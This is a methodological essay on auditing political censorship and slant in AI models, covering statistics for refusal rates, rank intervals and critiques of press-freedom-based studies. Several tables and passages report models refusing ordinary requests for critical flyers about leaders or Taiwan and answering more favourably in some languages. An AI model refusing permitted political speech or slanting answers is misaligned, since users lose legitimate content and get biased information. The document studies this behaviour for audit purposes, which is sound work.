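A standard error has to allow for the similarity between repeated answers to the same prompt. For a refusal rate p, measured with n prompts and k runs of each, the standard error is approximately:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / (nk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] )

The correlation ρ measures how alike a model's answers to the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (always the same). With 50 prompts, five runs of each and a refusal rate of 40%, an auditor who treats all 250 answers as independent gets a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If ρ is 0.8, the correct standard error is 6.3 points.

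*Model Audit*, the site built on the study by Waight and colleagues, acknowledges that the standard errors on its graph would be about 30% larger if they allowed for several judgements of the same prompt. That reduces precision as much as losing about 41% of the data. The researchers report that the larger errors make little difference to their results, which is plausible for large gaps between models, but they could matter for two models close together in a ranking.

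Ranks need margins of error of their own. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build them by comparing every pair of models on the same questions and counting the clear differences. For a ranking in which the most restrictive model comes first, a model's range is:

highest possible rank = 1 + number of models that are clearly more restrictive

lowest possible rank = number of models − number that are clearly less restrictive

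If two of ten models are clearly more restrictive than a given model and five are clearly less so, it ranks somewhere from third to fifth. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests, which need a correction for multiple comparisons. Without one, at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor would expect about two false differences even if all ten models were the same.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate observation. When they instead treated each subject as one observation, to allow for a test that covered other subjects, the ranges widened and overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The wording of the questions made much less difference. The choice of political topics probably matters in a similar way, since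 a model may censor answers about protests more than answers about history.

Auditors often estimate the uncertainty in a ranking by bootstrapping, which means redrawing their data at random many times and recalculating the ranks to get a range for each model. This can fail when models are tied. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Ranges based on pairwise tests still contained the true ranks 98% of the time when there were ties. Ties are likely in political audits because many American models refuse almost nothing.

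The same paper offers a way to predict the range of ranks a model would fall within on a new topic, but it needs many topics to be informative. With the eight topics in Pan and Xu's list and the usual 5% allowance for error within each topic, the method can't guarantee more than about 73% confidence unless the range runs from first place to last. An auditor with eight topics should therefore be cautious about applying a ranking to a ninth.

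Some differences are clear but too small to matter. With enough prompts, an auditor could establish that one model refuses 2.0% of the time and another 2.4%. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and ranking one model above another only if the difference is clearly larger than that. The auditor should choose the margin before looking at the results.

### Reporting the results

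The separate rates should come first, with any combined score after them. If the auditor of models A and B had used 200 prompts and run each five times, with a ρ of 0.8, the main table would look like this:

| Share of all prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 40% ± 6.2 | 5% ± 2.8 |
| Answers with an omission | 5% ± 2.8 | 40% ± 6.2 |
| Slanted answers | 10% ± 3.8 | 25% ± 5.5 |

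The margins are 95% intervals, calculated by treating repeated answers to the same prompt as related. The table should also give the share of prompts that received a full answer with no omission or slant, because readers can't work this out from the other rows. Each country and language needs its own version of the table, along with the number of failed requests and the range of possible results under different treatments of refusals.

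An auditor who publishes a ranking should give each model's place as a range, such as "third to fifth", next to its score. Models whose ranges overlap shouldn't get separate headlines.

Any combined score should come with its weights, the reasons for them, and the results under several alternatives, including equal weights and at least one set proposed by someone who disagrees with the auditor. For two models, the auditor can state the weight at which their order changes: B is more restricted than A only if refusals count for less than 42% of the score. For twenty models, a table can show each model's best and worst rank under all the weights tried. If most of the order changes with the weights, the auditor should publish the separate rates without a ranking.

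## Using press-freedom ratings to choose countries and check results

Many auditors who publish separate results for each country use a press-freedom index to help interpret the pattern across countries. The Oversight Board used Freedom House's ratings to help sort countries into two groups, then compared the groups' refusal rates. Waight and colleagues used RSF's scores as a variable they expected their results to track.

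Sorting countries into groups by press freedom doesn't require a very precise index. A five-point error in Norway's score doesn't matter if Norway stays in the free group. But sorting assumes that countries within each group have similar press freedom, and that the two groups are otherwise similar. Free countries tend to be richer, and foreign newspapers cover them differently. Either of these could produce a gap between the groups.

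Tracking uses the whole range of scores, including countries in the middle, so one unusual country has less influence on the result. But it assumes the index measures what the auditor's theory is about. RSF's score covers violence against reporters and economic pressure on newspapers as well as state control, so two countries can have the same score for different reasons.

An auditor also needs to decide in advance how the results should be expected to vary with press freedom. Models could refuse more requests about repressive countries, praise those governments more in the countries' own languages, or criticise them more because there is more to criticise. Results that don't match the index are therefore not necessarily wrong.

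### Thirty-seven countries with a language of their own

If a government controls its country's press, and most of the text in a language comes from that country, a model should pick up the government's slant mainly in that language. To test this idea beyond China, Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The language also had to appear in Common Crawl, the collection of web pages behind many training sets, and GPT-4o had to translate it reasonably well. They chose 37 countries and grouped them by their average RSF score for 2022 and 2023, leaving out earlier years because RSF had changed its method.

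| RSF band | Countries |
|---|---|
| Good | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
| Problematic | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| Difficult | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

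They wrote 4,941 prompts about these countries, roughly 134 per country. The published counts imply that 3,108 concerned institutions, 1,278 leaders and 555 the country itself. In early 2025, the researchers gave every prompt to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, in English and in the national language. A judge model compared each pair of answers twice, once with both in English and once with both in the national language, and each time chose the answer more favourable to the country.

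The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in its own language. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the national language. Waight and colleagues suggest that competition between news outlets may explain this, since earlier research found that such competition can increase demand for negative news.

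The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models, which the researchers attribute to Claude's reluctance to judge political figures. The choice of leaders may also have contributed. GPT-4o picked up to two government and two opposition figures for each country, so nearly half of the leader prompts (630 of 1,278) were about the opposition. State media rarely praise opposition leaders, so press control should make answers about them less favourable in the national language. The judge also had to decide which answer was more favourable to the country, and it isn't obvious how to count criticism of an opposition leader. Reporting results separately for government and opposition figures would test the theory better.

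### Other languages, other measures, newer models

Waight and colleagues also asked 30 questions about the United States and China in each language, to check whether models are simply more polite in some languages. The answers generally showed no similar link with press freedom, so politeness is an unlikely explanation. Models did answer somewhat more favourably about China in the languages of less free countries, perhaps because some of those countries' media cover China positively.

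The English answers could also explain the gap. If English-language writers are unusually harsh about Turkmenistan, a neutral answer in Turkmen will look favourable by comparison. To check this, the researchers repeated a random 30% of the prompts with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. Chinese was the harder test because China's state media often defend other authoritarian governments, which should shrink the gap. The pattern held for all four models with Spanish, and for all but Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

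At a referee's suggestion, they also replaced RSF's index with five measures from V-Dem, including how often a government filters political information online and how far a country's media can deliver a single political doctrine. The results were similar. The link was weakest for a government's technical capacity to censor the internet, which makes sense because a government can have that capacity without using it. Haiti, by contrast, has little capacity to censor but limited media freedom.

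The 37 countries are less varied than their number suggests. All six in the top band are in northern Europe. Only ten are in the bottom two bands, and four of those are former Soviet republics in Central Asia. The bands therefore differ in wealth, in how much text people there put online and probably in how readily those people criticise their own country. No published check adjusts for these differences. The size of the language can't explain the pattern by itself, since Estonian has far fewer speakers than Vietnamese. India is a harder case for the theory because it shares a band with Turkmenistan despite having competitive elections and thousands of privately owned newspapers. If models are more favourable to India in Hindi, government-scripted news is unlikely to be the main reason.

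The four models are now obsolete. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* says the original article spent almost a year and a half in review, so the researchers reran their analyses on newer models. They report that "the findings hold steady", and their graph for GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. The graph covers 38 countries, apparently because it includes China as a reference point. The *Cross-National Audit* extends the test to models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The update excludes refusals, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the original ones.

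This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to older models. But the rerun uses the same countries and the same index, so if a factor such as wealth explains the first result, it could explain the second too.

### Countries the language rule leaves out

The 70% rule excludes Arabic, Spanish and English, which removes the Arab states, Cuba, Venezuela, Britain and the United States. The study also omits Russia and Iran. It leaves out Myanmar and Cambodia even though most speakers of Burmese and Khmer live there, perhaps because GPT-4o translated those languages badly. The study therefore doesn't cover many of the governments that control their press most tightly.

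A language can also pass the test without being the main language of a country's media. Most Afrikaans speakers live in South Africa, but only about a tenth of South Africans speak it as their first language, and many of the country's leading newspapers are in English. RSF's score for South Africa may therefore not reflect the conditions for people writing in Afrikaans.

Languages shared by several countries could help test the theory that state media influence models through their share of the text in a language. RSF puts both Cuba and Vietnam in its lowest band, but Cuba has only about 2% of the world's Spanish speakers. If the theory is right, the gap between Spanish and English answers about Cuba should be much smaller than the gap between Vietnamese and English answers about Vietnam. An equally large gap would suggest another cause. However, the share of speakers is only a rough guide,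 because Cuban outlets may produce a large share of the Spanish text about Cuba.

The vaccine study by Waight and colleagues gives this reasoning some support. When a country's vaccine schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local vaccination age in an estimated 8% of answers if 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and in an estimated 17% if 98% lived there.

English needs a different design because it is the baseline. If English text favours the US government, the English answers about other countries are still usable, but the answers about the United States have no baseline. An auditor could compare them with answers in French and Japanese, but any difference would be hard to attribute to one government, since people in dozens of countries write in English.

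### Ten countries in two groups

The Oversight Board looked first at countries' laws. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO count the Board cites, so having such a law doesn't distinguish many countries. To classify a country as restrictive, the Board required an explicit law against criticising authority and evidence that the authorities actively enforced it. It then used Freedom House's ratings to check enforcement.

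This is a sensible rule, but the Board applied it only to clear cases. Freedom House rates all five restrictive countries Not Free and all five permissive ones Free, so the audit can't separate the effect of a speech law from the effect of an authoritarian government. Adding Spain would help, because Freedom House rates it Free although its courts have convicted people of insulting the Crown. Adding countries rated Partly Free, such as Indonesia, would show whether refusals rise gradually as freedom declines or only for the most notorious governments.

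For critical flyers and limericks, models refused most often about four of the restrictive countries. Taiwan came fifth and the remaining restrictive country sixth. The flyers about named leaders show how much treatment varied within each group. The table gives the number that three of the models wrote out of five:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
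| Donald Trump (US) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charles III (UK) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| King Sihamoni (Cambodia) | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

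Gemini and Llama treated Erdogan like the leader of a permissive country. Turkey is probably the restrictive country that ranked below Taiwan.

### What the odds ratio means

The Board's odds ratio of 8.63 for flyers and limericks, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.10, doesn't mean that models were 8.63 times as likely to refuse when the country was restrictive. Their refusal rates of 34% and 14% differ by a factor of 2.4. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals for each request that the model fulfils, so the overall percentages give an odds ratio of:

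(34 / 66) / (14 / 86) = 3.2

The Board's estimate is higher mainly because it accounts for differences between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, which lowers the overall percentages. If a model refuses 14% of requests about permissive countries, an odds ratio of 8.63 means it would refuse 58% of those about restrictive ones. At the ends of the interval, it would refuse 31% or 82%.

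That range is very wide for a dataset of 13,524 answers. Only about 4,000 of the requests were for flyers and limericks, but the number of countries matters more. More answers about Thailand would give a better estimate of how models treat Thailand, but the Board wants to know how they treat countries that punish criticism, and it has five examples. With m countries in each group, the standard error of the gap between the two groups' refusal rates is roughly:

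SE = √( (2 / m) × (σ² + p(1 − p) / n) )

Here σ is how much refusal rates vary between countries in the same group, p is the average refusal rate and n is the number of answers per country. If σ is 10 percentage points, p is 25% and n is 400, the standard error with five countries in each group is 6.5 points. Collecting ten times as many answers per country would reduce it only to 6.3, while doubling the number of countries would reduce it to 4.6.

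Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the Board's result. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten countries, only two produce a group that ranks at least as high as the restrictive countries did. If equally lopsided results in the other direction count too, the probability is 4 in 252, or 1.6%. Other differences between the groups, such as wealth or political system, could still explain the result.

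### Taiwan

Taiwan has strong protection for free speech, but the ten models refused an average of 23.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 11% for the other four permissive places. The two Claude models account for about three-fifths of that difference. Claude Opus refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four, while Sonnet refused 47.5% and 7.5%.

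The Board's table of Taiwan results, which seems to mislabel GPT-5.2, probably mislabels five other models too. The numbers fit the refusal rates in the Board's text if the rows are in alphabetical order, with GPT-5.2 before GPT-5 mini:

| Published label | Label that fits | Taiwan | Other four | All five, calculated | All five, in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 4% |
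| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 22.4% | 22.9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | 42.5% | 28.2% | 31.1% | Not given |

The new labels are inferred from the arithmetic and did not come from the Board. They don't affect the averages over all ten models, but they change which models seem to treat Taiwan differently. Under the new labels, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, refused requests about Taiwan nearly ten times as often as requests about the other permissive places. The published table attributes that gap to a Google model.

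Freedom House's rating of Taiwan measures how freely people in Taiwan can speak. It doesn't measure China's interest in restricting what others say about Taiwan, which is stronger than any other government's. An auditor who sorts countries by domestic freedom will therefore misclassify any place where the strongest pressure to censor speech about it comes from abroad.

Models may also be refusing because Taiwan's status is disputed. Asking for the same flyers and limericks about Kosovo, which many countries don't recognise, would help to test this. If models often refuse those requests too, they may be avoiding disputed territories in general. If they refuse only about Taiwan, Beijing's influence on training text or on companies' caution becomes a more likely explanation. Asking for criticism of Taiwan's housing policy, which has little to do with China, would also help.

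### Whether raters and models learned from the same news

Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, presents the two studies together as evidence that China's information controls may affect American models, but notes that neither shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing. Although the studies use different methods, they may not independently confirm each other, because both rely on ratings by people who may have read the same news that the models trained on.

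Press-freedom ratings and model refusals can be correlated because both reflect a country's reputation. Suppose English-language newspapers often report arrests for insulting Thailand's king. Experts who rate Thailand read those reports, and models learn from them, so Thailand's reputation may affect both its rating and whether a model refuses to criticise the king. If 70% of the variation in an index comes from real differences in press freedom and 30% from unrelated differences in reputation, and refusals depend only on those differences in reputation, the index and the refusals will still have a correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55, even though press freedom has no effect on the models.

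This objection applies most strongly to the Oversight Board's comparison. The prompts were in English, and the Board chose restrictive countries that already feature prominently in debates about content moderation. Training data probably contains more about repression in those countries than in others. Someone in Brisbane who asks for the flyer is still refused, but the models may have learned that caution from reports about repression, without any direct influence from the governments.

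The objection is weaker against Waight and colleagues, who measured the difference between a model's answers in two languages. But a country's bad reputation in English text could still make the English answers harsher and widen the gap. Their comparison with Chinese is therefore the most useful check, because Chinese text depends less on Western reporting. Three of the four models still showed the pattern in that comparison.

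Their V-Dem results are a less complete reply. V-Dem's experts answer narrower questions than RSF's, so the results show that the pattern doesn't depend on RSF's questions or weights. But V-Dem's experts may follow the same news as RSF's. The established indices also agree on most countries, so replacing one with another was likely to give a similar result.

### Criteria that depend less on reputation

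Auditors can reduce this problem by using records that don't require anyone to judge how free a country is. The best variable for testing the theory about training text would be the share of text in each language that comes from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, the 2026 study of web text, estimates that share for many languages. Another option is the State Media Monitor, which classifies outlets by ownership, funding and editorial autonomy. Carragher used it to identify 298 state-controlled news sites in 80 countries. An auditor could then calculate the share of a country's news traffic that goes to such sites.

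For the theory that models reproduce speech laws, legal and administrative records are more relevant:

| Record | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | Whether criticising the authorities is a crime, and the maximum sentence | Many countries don't enforce these laws |
| Prosecutions | How often the authorities punish critics | Numbers fall when people are too afraid to speak |
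| Takedown records | What governments ask Google, Meta and X to remove | Records are sparse where the government blocks the service, as in China |

Researchers should classify takedown requests by reason, because a democracy may send thousands about fraud or child abuse. They should count prosecutions relative to population, and count those for criticising leaders separately from those for offences such as incitement to violence.

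Models can also learn about laws and trials from the news, so these records don't fully remove the problem. The most informative countries are those whose records and reputations don't match. An auditor could count English-language news articles about arrests for political speech, then compare countries that have many prosecutions but little coverage with countries that have few prosecutions but a lot of coverage. If models refuse more questions about the heavily covered countries, reputation is the better explanation. If they refuse more questions about the countries with many prosecutions, they probably learned the restrictions some other way, perhaps from local text.

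The results for Turkey suggest that neither explanation may be enough. Turkish prosecutors have opened thousands of cases for insulting the president, and foreign newspapers have covered them widely, yet Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer they were asked for about Erdogan.
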